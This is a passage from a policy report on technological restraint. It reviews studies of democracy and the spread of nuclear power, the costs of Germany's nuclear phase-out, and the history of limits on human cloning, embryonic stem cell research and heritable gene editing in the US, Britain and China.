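ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + …

where *p* is the probability that a country connects its first reactor in a given year and each *X* is a characteristic of the country or the period. Raising *X*₁ by one unit, with everything else unchanged, multiplies the odds by *e* to the power of β₁. These are some results from their main model, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors:

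| | Odds ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in electricity demand | 13.5 | 3.4 to 53 |
| Dependence on imported fuel | 2.9 | 1.3 to 6.6 |
| Larger economy* | 2.3 | 1.5 to 3.8 |
| Foreign policy closer to that of the US* | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| More democracy* | 0.97 | 0.57 to 1.65 |
| More liberalised electricity market* | 0.44 | 0.17 to 1.1 |

*Effect of an increase of one standard deviation.

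An odds ratio of 13.5 multiplies the odds of connecting a first reactor, not the probability. A country with a 1 per cent chance of connecting its first reactor in a given year would have a 12 per cent chance if its demand were growing fast. A 50 per cent chance would rise to 93 per cent.

The odds ratio for democracy is almost exactly 1, so the best estimate is that democracy makes no difference. But the interval is wide, because only about 30 countries connected a first reactor during the period. A one-standard-deviation increase in democracy could plausibly cut the odds by 43 per cent or raise them by 65 per cent. Brutschin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect.

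The result also depends on what they count as introducing nuclear power. When they used the year construction began, which is closer to what Neumann and colleagues measured, more democracy went with 28 per cent lower odds of introducing it, though this could be due to chance. By this measure, a nuclear weapons programme raised the odds about sevenfold, although it had made no clear difference to when countries connected their reactors to the grid.

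Brutschin and colleagues think Neumann's team left out an important variable, membership of Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc. The Soviet Union supplied reactors to its allies in eastern Europe, none of which were democracies. Suppose the world contains ten Soviet allies, 20 other autocracies and 20 democracies. The Soviet Union helps five of its allies build reactors, and two countries in each of the other groups build their own. Then 23 per cent of all autocracies have reactors (seven of 30), compared with 10 per cent of democracies. The other autocracies are no more likely to have reactors than the democracies, but grouping them with the Soviet allies makes it look as if autocracy promotes nuclear power.

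Timing could cause a similar mistake. Many countries became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, when few countries of any kind were introducing nuclear power. Unless a study accounts for this, democracy might appear to have discouraged them from introducing it.

These are good objections. Brutschin and colleagues found that Comecon members had more than four times the odds of countries outside both Comecon and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. OECD members had a similar advantage. But none of their reported models includes both Comecon membership and the democracy score, so they did not directly test whether Soviet help explains the result Neumann's team found.

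Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues (2020) came closer to such a test in *Nuclear Power Worldwide*. They sorted 177 countries, as of 2017, into 31 with working reactors, 37 potential newcomers and 109 with no nuclear plans. They measured democratic freedom on a scale from 0 to 1, based on ratings by the American organisation Freedom House. A country at the top of the scale had about 92 per cent lower odds of being a potential newcomer, rather than having no nuclear plans, than an otherwise similar country at the bottom. Their analysis also included whether a country had belonged to the Soviet Union or been one of its allies, which made no clear difference to these odds.

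The pattern was almost the reverse for countries that already had reactors. A Soviet past multiplied the odds of having one by about 12, and freedom had no statistically significant effect. This suggests that Soviet help partly explains which countries already had reactors, although autocracies are now more interested than democracies in starting nuclear power programs.

Only four of the 37 potential newcomers were building reactors, however. A country counted as a potential newcomer if it had signed a single agreement on nuclear cooperation, and Sorge and colleagues describe most of the plans as vague. Three of the four were buying their reactors from Russia, which was lending Belarus and Bangladesh about 90 per cent of the cost. Autocracies may appear more interested in nuclear power partly because Russia is more eager to sell reactors to them than to democracies.

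The findings of other studies also differ. According to Brutschin and colleagues, Gourley and Stulberg found that democracy had no significant effect on whether a country starts building reactors. Csereklyei and colleagues found that democracies build them faster, while Thurner and colleagues found that autocracies do. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since a government might be slow to approve a reactor and then quick to build it. But together they provide little evidence that type of government has a large and consistent effect.

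The control variables may hide part of the effect of democracy. For example, if democracies are more likely to open their electricity markets to competition, and companies in competitive markets avoid building reactors, then democracy discourages nuclear power indirectly. In a model that controls for market liberalisation, this effect will be counted as the market's. Leaving out countries that never expressed an interest in nuclear power could also hide some of the effect, if voters were the reason their governments were not interested.

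Democracy scores mostly measure whether elections are free and whether the executive faces some limits. They don't measure how far a country divides power, which is a bigger problem for the argument about restraint. France and the United States have both scored near the top for most of the past half-century, but opponents had far more ways to stop a plant in the United States than in France. A statistical test of whether divided power stops reactors would have to count the institutions whose consent a builder needs, and none of these studies does that.

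Studies of first reactors also can't explain why countries later gave up nuclear power. In the data of Brutschin and colleagues, the clearest cases of restraint are either missing or hard to tell apart from a lack of interest. Italy introduced nuclear power in 1964 and West Germany in 1966, and nothing that happened there afterwards affects the results. The United States introduced it in 1957, long before its opponents were strong enough to hold up many plants. Austria never connected a reactor, so it counts the same as Kuwait, even though Austria had built a plant and its voters had rejected it.

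The same limitation affects their finding on accidents. They found no clear effect of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima on when countries connected their first reactors, but they looked only at the year of each accident and the two years after it. A typical first reactor took about six years to build, so if an accident persuaded a government not to start one, that reactor would usually have opened after those three years.

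Brutschin and colleagues have a simpler explanation for why nuclear power stopped spreading to new countries. By the early 1990s, almost every rich country or Soviet ally with fast-growing demand for electricity already had it. The exceptions were Turkey, which was politically unstable, and fuel exporters such as Australia and Norway. Most other countries lacked the money, the demand or a willing supplier. If this is right, most countries without nuclear power fail the test of demand and do not count as cases of restraint.

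This evidence gives little support to the claim that democracies are worse than autocracies at holding back a technology. The studies of which countries started building nuclear power suggest either that democracies were more reluctant or that being a democracy made little difference. Only the finding that democracies build faster supports the claim.

### What did restraint cost?

The strongest evidence on cost comes from Germany, which shut more than half of its nuclear capacity in the years after the Fukushima accident. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data and machine learning to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a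 year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

In an earlier version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated a higher cost of about $12 billion a year, or roughly €11 billion at the time. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* attributes $8.7 billion of this to air pollution, with each life valued at $7.9 million. That corresponds to the roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year from burning more coal. The estimate left out deaths in neighbouring countries, which German smoke also reaches.

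AI Impacts also reports that running more expensive plants cost $1.6 billion a year and the extra carbon emissions did $1.8 billion of harm, while closing the reactors saved only $0.2 billion in nuclear waste and accident risk. Including the air pollution deaths, the net cost was $11.9 billion.

Some people object to putting a price on a life, and others would choose a different price. The choice affects the size of the phase-out's net cost, but not whether there was one. At $4 million per life, the net cost would fall to about $7.6 billion a year. Even if we ignored the deaths altogether, it would be $3.2 billion a year.

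The result is more sensitive to the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate this risk, or the harm an accident would do, to consider the phase-out worthwhile. For a major accident that would do €500 billion of damage, at the bottom of the published range (€3 billion a year), closing the reactors would be worthwhile if the annual chance of one exceeded 0.6 per cent, or about one every 170 years. At the top of the range, the chance would have to exceed 1.6 per cent, or about one every 60 years.

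The world has had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of a major accident each year. German reactors may well have been safer than the one at Chernobyl. On these numbers the phase-out was not worth it, though someone who expected an accident to cost several trillion euros could reasonably disagree.

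The estimate also depends on what replaced the reactors. Germany could have avoided much of the pollution by closing its coal plants before its reactors. The €3 billion to €8 billion is therefore better described as the cost of giving up nuclear power while still burning coal. The cost might be much lower in a country with plenty of wind or hydroelectric power.

For the United States there is only a rough calculation, by Heninger. The country generates about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours). Heninger assumes that a fifth of this could move from coal to nuclear power without much change to the rest of the system, because shifts of about that size had recently happened. Between 2010 and 2022, for instance, coal's share fell from 45 to 20 per cent. Heninger also assumes that under different regulation, nuclear electricity could be $20 per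 megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The saving is then

4,000 million MWh × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year

or about 4 per cent of what Americans spend on electricity.

The $20 gap is the weakest part. Heninger starts with $150 per megawatt-hour for new American nuclear power, of which about 80 per cent, or $120, pays for construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. If American companies could do the same, construction would cost $30 and the total would be $60. Heninger's sources put coal at anywhere from $50 to $160 and natural gas at $40 to $70, so the saving could be very different:

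| Comparison | Nuclear saves, per MWh | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Heninger's estimate | $20 | $16 billion |
| Nuclear at $60, coal at $160 | $100 | $80 billion |
| Nuclear at $60, coal at $70 | $10 | $8 billion |
| Nuclear at $60, gas at $55 | −$5 | −$4 billion |
| Nuclear at $90, coal at $70 | −$20 | −$16 billion |

In the last row, American companies halve their construction costs, but those costs stay above South Korea's. Nuclear power would then cost more than cheap coal, so replacing that coal would lose money. Heninger acknowledges that the saving would be marginal if nuclear power replaced gas, which has been cheap in the United States since the late 2000s.

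The calculation also assumes that regulation explains the whole difference between American and South Korean costs, which the evidence on construction costs does not support. The difference is $90 per megawatt-hour, so if regulation caused 30 per cent of it, better rules would lower the price only to $123. A $20 saving implies that coal costs $80, and for nuclear power to beat that price, regulation would have to explain more than 78 per cent of the difference. Some of that regulation also prevents accidents, and Heninger's calculation doesn't subtract the value of the safety a country would lose by repealing it.

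The harm from burning coal is probably a much larger part of the cost than the lost saving on electricity. Heninger uses estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour from coal, three from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. Replacing 800 terawatt-hours of coal power with nuclear would therefore prevent about 20,000 deaths and 640 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. Heninger values the avoided emissions at roughly $30 billion. If each life is valued as in the German study, the deaths alone would come to $158 billion a year, ten times the saving on electricity. Even replacing the same amount of gas power would prevent more than 2,000 deaths a year.

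These death rates are averages, and American coal plants with modern filters may kill fewer people. The total is also an estimate of what a fully nuclear alternative might have achieved, and slower growth in demand would have prevented some of those nuclear plants anyway. Still, if regulation stopped even a tenth of them, that would have led to about 2,000 additional deaths a year.

So at least some democracies have held back a technology at great expense, which weakens the argument that they only give up things nobody really wants. But a loss can be large for society without being large for any identifiable person. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports that the phase-out raised electricity prices, which increased most producers' profits at the expense of consumers. Each household paid a little more, and nobody could tell which deaths were due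 to the extra coal smoke. The people who bore most of the loss therefore had little reason to organise against the phase-out, and neither did most producers.

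## Limits on cloning people and editing embryos

Germany gave up nuclear power at a cost of billions of euros a year. Limits on human cloning and germline editing have so far cost much less, because there was no industry to close when governments adopted them. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person, and the only gene-edited children come from one scientist's project in China, even though the US Congress has never made either practice a crime.

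### Why Congress never banned human cloning

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from a cell of an adult ewe. They had transferred nuclei into 277 eggs to get one lamb. On 4 March, President Bill Clinton barred the use of federal money to clone people and asked private laboratories to hold off. In June, a federal bioethics commission recommended a law against cloning people, which would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

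A ban looked easy to pass. In a May 2001 Gallup poll, 88 per cent of Americans said cloning humans was morally wrong. A year later, 90 per cent opposed cloning to produce a baby. People were more divided about medical uses. In the 2002 poll, 59 per cent favoured cloning organs for transplants, but only 34 per cent favoured cloning embryos for research.

Congress deadlocked over whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well as for making babies. A scientist who wants stem cells that match a patient can clone an embryo from the patient by the method used to make Dolly the sheep, grow it for about five days and take out the cells, which destroys the embryo. To clone a baby, a doctor would place the embryo in a womb instead. Members of Congress who believed that an embryo has a right to life wanted to forbid making cloned embryos for any purpose. They also doubted that anyone could stop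 a doctor from implanting one once laboratories had a supply. Members who hoped for new treatments wanted to forbid only implantation.

The House passed a ban on all human cloning in July 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in February 2003, by 241 to 155. Offenders would have faced up to ten years in prison. Both times, the House first rejected an alternative that would have allowed cloning for research. In the Senate, neither side could get the 60 votes out of 100 needed to end debate. In 2007, supporters of research brought a bill to the House that would have banned only cloning to produce babies, and it lost by 213 votes to 204.

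On a scale of strictness, a ban on cloned babies lies between no law and a ban on all cloning, so in Tsebelis's model both sides should have accepted it as a compromise. But opponents of embryo research thought it would be worse than having no law, because scientists would in effect have to destroy every cloned embryo they made. The two sides' preferences were roughly these:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
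|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of embryo research | Ban on cloned babies only | No law | Ban on all cloning |
| Opponents of embryo research | Ban on all cloning | No law | Ban on cloned babies only |

Cloning a baby legally was still hard. In 1998, after the physicist Richard Seed announced plans for a cloning clinic, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, which it would refuse while the method was unsafe. Some lawyers doubt that the agency has this power, since a cloned embryo is not obviously a drug. California had already banned reproductive cloning in 1997, and about 15 states had laws on cloning by 2008. California and New Jersey allowed cloning for research, but Arkansas and Michigan banned that too.

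Britain had less trouble because it had already decided to allow embryo research. In November 2001 a court ruled that the existing law did not cover cloned embryos because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Within three weeks, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made placing a cloned embryo in a woman a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Cloning for research stayed legal under licence.

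In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature a protocol against cloning human beings. The protocol avoided the American dispute by letting each country decide what counts as a human being. It is part of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on medicine and human rights. Britain has not joined the convention because it found the rules on embryo research too strict. Germany has also stayed out, but because it found those rules too weak.

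The same dispute arose at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and their allies held out for a ban on all human cloning. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, that called on countries to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity. Hardly any government defended cloning babies, but there is still no worldwide treaty against it.

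### What a limit on stem cell funding did

The argument about embryos also led to a funding restriction whose effects economists could measure. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells, which can become any kind of cell in the body. The company Geron had helped pay for the work because the Dickey–Wicker amendment barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines, but not on new ones. His decision allowed the first federal grants in the field, on less generous terms than scientists had expected under Clinton's plans.

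To measure the policy's effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American scientists would have published without it. They compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields had an American breakthrough in 1998 and attracted similar excitement, but the policy did not apply to RNA interference. They counted later papers that cited 16 founding papers on stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and separated American papers from foreign ones.

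Suppose American and foreign scientists each publish 200 papers on RNA interference in a year, while foreigners publish 100 on stem cells and Americans publish 40. If the two fields would otherwise have developed alike, American stem cell output is 60 per cent below the expected level. The actual shortfall was about that large in 2003, the worst year, and 35 to 40 per cent over the whole period. It averaged 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

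The policy may not have caused all of the decline. American output was already 51 per cent below expectations in 2001, and work on most of that year's papers must have begun before Bush announced the policy in August. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged some scientists.

Private money probably explains much of the recovery. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists kept this work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33 per cent on average, then recovered almost completely. Output at other American institutions fell by 46 per cent and recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

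Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers from 1999 to 2010, and American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of them, the same share as in RNA interference. The two results are compatible because only 42 of these papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a steep drop in those years hardly changes the total for the decade.

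Stricter limits seem to have had more effect. Ten countries where laws or customs constrained the research, including Germany, Italy and Japan, produced 25 per cent of papers on RNA interference but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Some of this difference may reflect scientists' own objections to the work. Still, the difference suggests that a government can slow research for a decade by restricting the work itself, whereas if it only withholds funding, other funders can replace the money within a few years.

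The United States held back part of its stem cell research while foreign rivals continued, and it kept its lead. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a chance to make their mark in the field. Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea also encouraged the research. The United States still published four times as many papers as Britain, which came second.

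### Licences in Britain and a funding rider in the United States

Britain's system for embryo research grew out of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. Six years later a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins.

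Many members of Parliament wanted a complete ban on embryo research. In 1985 the House of Commons backed a bill to impose one by 238 votes to 66 at an early stage, but opponents stopped it from passing by using up the time available for it. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for the 14-day rule, and in 1990 the Commons voted to allow research by 364 to 193. Since 1991 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has licensed every IVF clinic and embryo research project. Creating or keeping an embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) notes that the policy expert Verity Harding uses IVF as one of three examples of how democracies can shape a technology.

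For its first 25 years the rule barely restricted research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for 14 days. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for almost that long and ended their experiments because of the limit. In 2024 the authority proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

British law lets scientists edit embryos for research but forbids anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2016 the country's fertility regulator licensed the biologist Kathy Niakan to edit embryos with CRISPR to study the first days of development. The Oviedo Convention, which about 30 countries have ratified, permits changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants.

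The fullest survey of national rules is *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), by the philosopher Françoise Baylis and three colleagues. They looked for laws, regulations, guidelines and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. They coded laboratory research separately from starting a pregnancy:

| | Research on edited embryos | Pregnancy with an edited embryo |
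|---|---|---|
| Explicitly permitted | 11 | 0 |
| Prohibited | 23 | 75 |
| Unclear or not addressed | 62 | 21 |

Five of the 75 prohibitions allow exceptions. The survey counts a guideline with no penalty the same as a criminal law, which makes restraint look somewhat firmer than it is. Two of the four researchers worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. In 2019 the center's *What Rider?* counted just over 40 countries with actual laws against it. More countries have passed laws since. Japan relied on guidelines until 17 July 2026, when its parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

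The United States relies on a funding rider of about a hundred words, first passed by Congress in December 2015, to limit embryo editing. A company that wants to test a new drug or biological product on people normally applies to the FDA and can begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging any application that involves a heritable change to an embryo, and requires it to treat the application as never received. The 30 days therefore never start, and testing the product without clearance would break the ordinary drug laws.

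This makes the rider much stronger than the limit on stem cell funding. Private donations could replace federal grants for stem cell research, but they don't remove the need for FDA permission.

Congress has to renew the rider every year, which has proved easier than passing a cloning ban. The rider is part of a large spending bill that the government needs to keep running, so its supporters don't need to find 60 Senate votes for it alone. It also doesn't restrict laboratory research, so it avoids the dispute that blocked the cloning bills. A House subcommittee dropped the rider in 2019, but the full Appropriations Committee restored it by voice vote about two weeks later, on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). The House's spending bill for the 2027 fiscal year contains it again, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on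 the Storm Part 1*.

### The gene-edited babies in China

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5*, which makes a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing the sperm. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, so nobody knows whether they protect the girls from HIV. A third edited child was born in 2019.

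Chinese rules from 2003 already barred clinics from implanting genetically altered embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors used a general law against practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. It found that they had forged ethics documents. Foong (2025) reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that He Jiankui has continued gene-editing research since leaving prison, without government support.

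China then tightened its rules. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes six proposals that leading Chinese ethicists published in *Nature* in May 2019, including better registration and monitoring of research. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has allowed prison sentences of up to seven years in the most serious cases of implanting an edited or cloned human embryo.

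The case counts against the idea that one-party rule gives a country a single point of control. The experiment involved a university scientist, a fertility clinic and several hospital staff, and nobody in authority stopped it. But one breach can't show that breaches are more likely under one-party rule than in a democracy. It could have happened in any country with IVF clinics and skilled biologists, and several American scientists knew about the plan but did not make it public. Authoritarian rule does not always lead to a breach, either. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but the health ministry called this premature and he apparently did not go ahead.

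China went from guidelines to a criminal law in a little over two years, whereas the US Congress has not passed a criminal law on cloning in the three decades since Dolly. But Britain, also a democracy, closed its cloning loophole in three weeks. How fast a country can pass a ban seems to depend more on how many people have to agree than on whether it holds elections.

### The dispute over a moratorium

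Scientists had been trying to agree on limits before the twins were born, holding international summits from 2015 that were partly modelled on Asilomar. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reviewed the many statements by academies, ethics councils and professional societies, and found that most opposed heritable editing for the time being. Few went as far as a committee of the US National Academies, which in 2017 tentatively supported it under strict conditions. Even after He Jiankui's announcement, the organisers of the 2018 summit said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials.

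In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of the developers of CRISPR, called for a moratorium instead. They suggested that no country should allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support at home. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, strongly backed the idea, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*.

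Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, preferred strict regulation. She thought a moratorium could last indefinitely and that it offered no route to responsible use. The two sides agreed that nobody should create a gene-edited baby yet, and disagreed mainly about whether a formal moratorium would add anything. Scientists who would respect one were already waiting, and He Jiankui had ignored existing rules. The best argument for a moratorium is that it would have given governments a common rule to enforce and made it harder for a rogue scientist to claim that experts were divided.

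No government adopted the proposal. For *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019) used interviews and a workshop to ask British scientists, doctors and others about governing heritable editing. They identify differences in values and health care between countries as a central problem for international rules. The World Health Organization published a framework in 2021 and proposed to review, within three years, how well countries had carried it out. It had not published a review by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

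The next call came on 27 May 2025, when the gene therapy industry's Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two of the field's scientific societies asked for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline, in the statement *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). The statement has no legal force, but according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*, the organisations hope it will guide national legislatures. They estimate that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

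These organisations also have their own interests. Their members develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, such as Casgevy, a therapy for sickle cell disease that the FDA approved in 2023. A scandal over edited babies could turn the public against these treatments too. As with Asilomar, self-interest may have made the restraint easier to organise.

### The start-ups that want to edit embryos

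Some companies want to end the wait. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie introduced Manhattan Project, which NPR (2025) described as the first company to announce plans for gene-edited babies. It later changed its name to Manhattan Genomics. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that it closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and that Tie then started another company, Origin Genomics.

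A second company, Preventive, had raised almost $30 million by late 2025. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic conditions. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, has made higher intelligence part of its pitch.

These companies can avoid the American rider by leaving the country. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, one of five countries that Baylis and colleagues found to have prohibitions with exceptions. Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States. Manhattan Genomics had openly campaigned to change the rider.

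Patents are another obstacle. The Broad Institute, where scientists developed some of the newest editing tools, forbids companies that license these tools from using them to make heritable changes to people. This gives a private research institute something close to a veto where its patents apply. The restriction would not stop a company that used other tools or worked where nobody enforced the patents.

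The restraint has held so far. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in late September that Origin Genomics was trying to prove that the benefits of its technology outweigh the risks. The company was still testing the technology in cells, and none of the three companies had announced a pregnancy.

### Were these restraints cheap?

Perhaps people have obeyed these limits only because there was little to gain from breaking them. Sandberg suspected this was true of reproductive cloning, and was mostly right. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two live babies, a rate no responsible doctor would accept for people. A few enthusiasts wanted to clone people anyway, including a religious sect that claimed without evidence in 2002 to have cloned a girl. But infertile couples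 who want a child have better options, and no serious company has tried to sell them cloning. Cloning therefore fails, or nearly fails, the test of demand.

Heritable editing has been unsafe too. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place or make a cell lose a whole chromosome. It can also change only some of an embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a tenth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful error, a test of five randomly chosen cells will miss it 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

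The medical demand is also small, because couples can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If a disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and each parent carries one, each embryo has a 25 per cent chance of inheriting the disease. With four embryos, the chance that all of them inherit it is only 0.4 per cent. Testing can't help if both parents have the disease, because every embryo will inherit it. An analysis of 19 disorders estimated that couples in this kind of position have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States. In a 2020 report, American and British academies estimated that there could be up to 200 couples in India who are certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and that there might be thousands in sub-Saharan Africa who are certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

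Demand could be wider than these figures suggest. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, says that if editing proves safe, it might also help older women who produce only a couple of embryos. If each of two embryos has a 25 per cent risk of inheriting a disease, the chance that both inherit it is 6 per cent. If a parent has one copy of a gene that causes disease on its own, the risk for each embryo is 50 per cent and the chance that both inherit the disease is 25 per cent.

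The largest market for heritable editing would probably be enhancement. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that there was no real benefit in using heritable editing against disease, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. But many genes affect intelligence, each slightly, and experts doubt that editing could raise it much, so bans on enhancement have mostly prevented something nobody could do.

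The public might accept some of these uses. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72 per cent of Americans approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19 per cent approved of doing it to make a baby more intelligent. A later Pew survey found majority support for treating disease this way in all 20 countries polled, but in 16 of them a majority also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and they give neither side a clear mandate.

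It is also somewhat circular to say that the bans gave up little because the technology was unsafe. Companies had little reason to pay to make it safe while no regulator would let them use it. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has edited embryos in the lab, thinks that mosaicism is a serious problem but that a well-funded company could solve it for particular diseases within a few years. The lack of evidence is partly a result of the restraint, as AI Impacts also found with geoengineering.

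Methods for editing embryos are improving. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which avoids some of CRISPR's worst errors. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported on 1 June 2026 that it had used base editing to correct harmful variants of two genes in human embryos with relatively high efficiency. The team cautioned against clinical use yet.

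In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026), Smith and Hunt still argued for waiting at least ten years, because there was little medical need and nobody had shown the method to be safe. If the method becomes safe, the case for waiting will rest only on the small medical need and the unresolved ethical questions. One company now has $30 million in backing, which shows demand for heritable editing, so the next few years will test restraint better than the last ten did.

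### How Britain allowed mitochondrial donation

One heritable technique, mitochondrial donation, has moved from prohibition to use. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry 37 genes of their own, and children inherit them from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, so the child has nuclear genes from two parents and a tiny amount of DNA from the donor. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her children.

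The British Parliament kept mitochondrial donation illegal while the fertility authority commissioned several expert reviews and consulted the public. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted to allow it by 382 to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Clinics still needed a licence and separate approval for each patient. The authority licensed a centre in Newcastle in 2017. In July 2025 the centre's doctors reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies, all healthy at birth. The babies' faulty mitochondrial DNA was either undetectable or at levels unlikely to cause disease.

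Opponents had warned that this would lead to designer babies. A decade after the vote, Parliament still forbids any pregnancy with an embryo whose nuclear DNA has been edited. So it seems possible to relax a ban for one purpose and keep the rest in force, at least where clinics need a licence and a regulator inspects them. But the slow pace was bad for patients, because ten years passed between the vote and the first published births, and some women may have become too old to benefit.

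The United States blocks the same treatment, because the rider covers any heritable change to an embryo. In 2016 the New York doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy after a related procedure, completed in Mexico to avoid American rules. The FDA told Zhang's company the following year to stop marketing the technique. American women who carry these diseases and want the treatment cannot get it at home, though a British clinic can provide it, because the rider bars the FDA from even considering an application.

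## Conditions for restraint drawn from collections of cases

The histories of four technologies can show how people restrained them, but four cases are too few to show which circumstances made restraint possible. Several researchers have gathered larger collections, mostly to find out whether anyone could slow down AI.

### Three collections

AI Impacts set out to learn when concern about harm to others can overcome a large, concrete incentive to pursue a technology. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then answer a standard set of questions about the promising ones, including how much value people gave up. By late 2023 they had studied three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Another 11 candidates, including airships and fracking, had not yet been studied. Jeffrey Heninger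 wrote the case studies. Rick Korzekwa drew general lessons from them, but warned that the write-up was "somewhat more confident than my beliefs".

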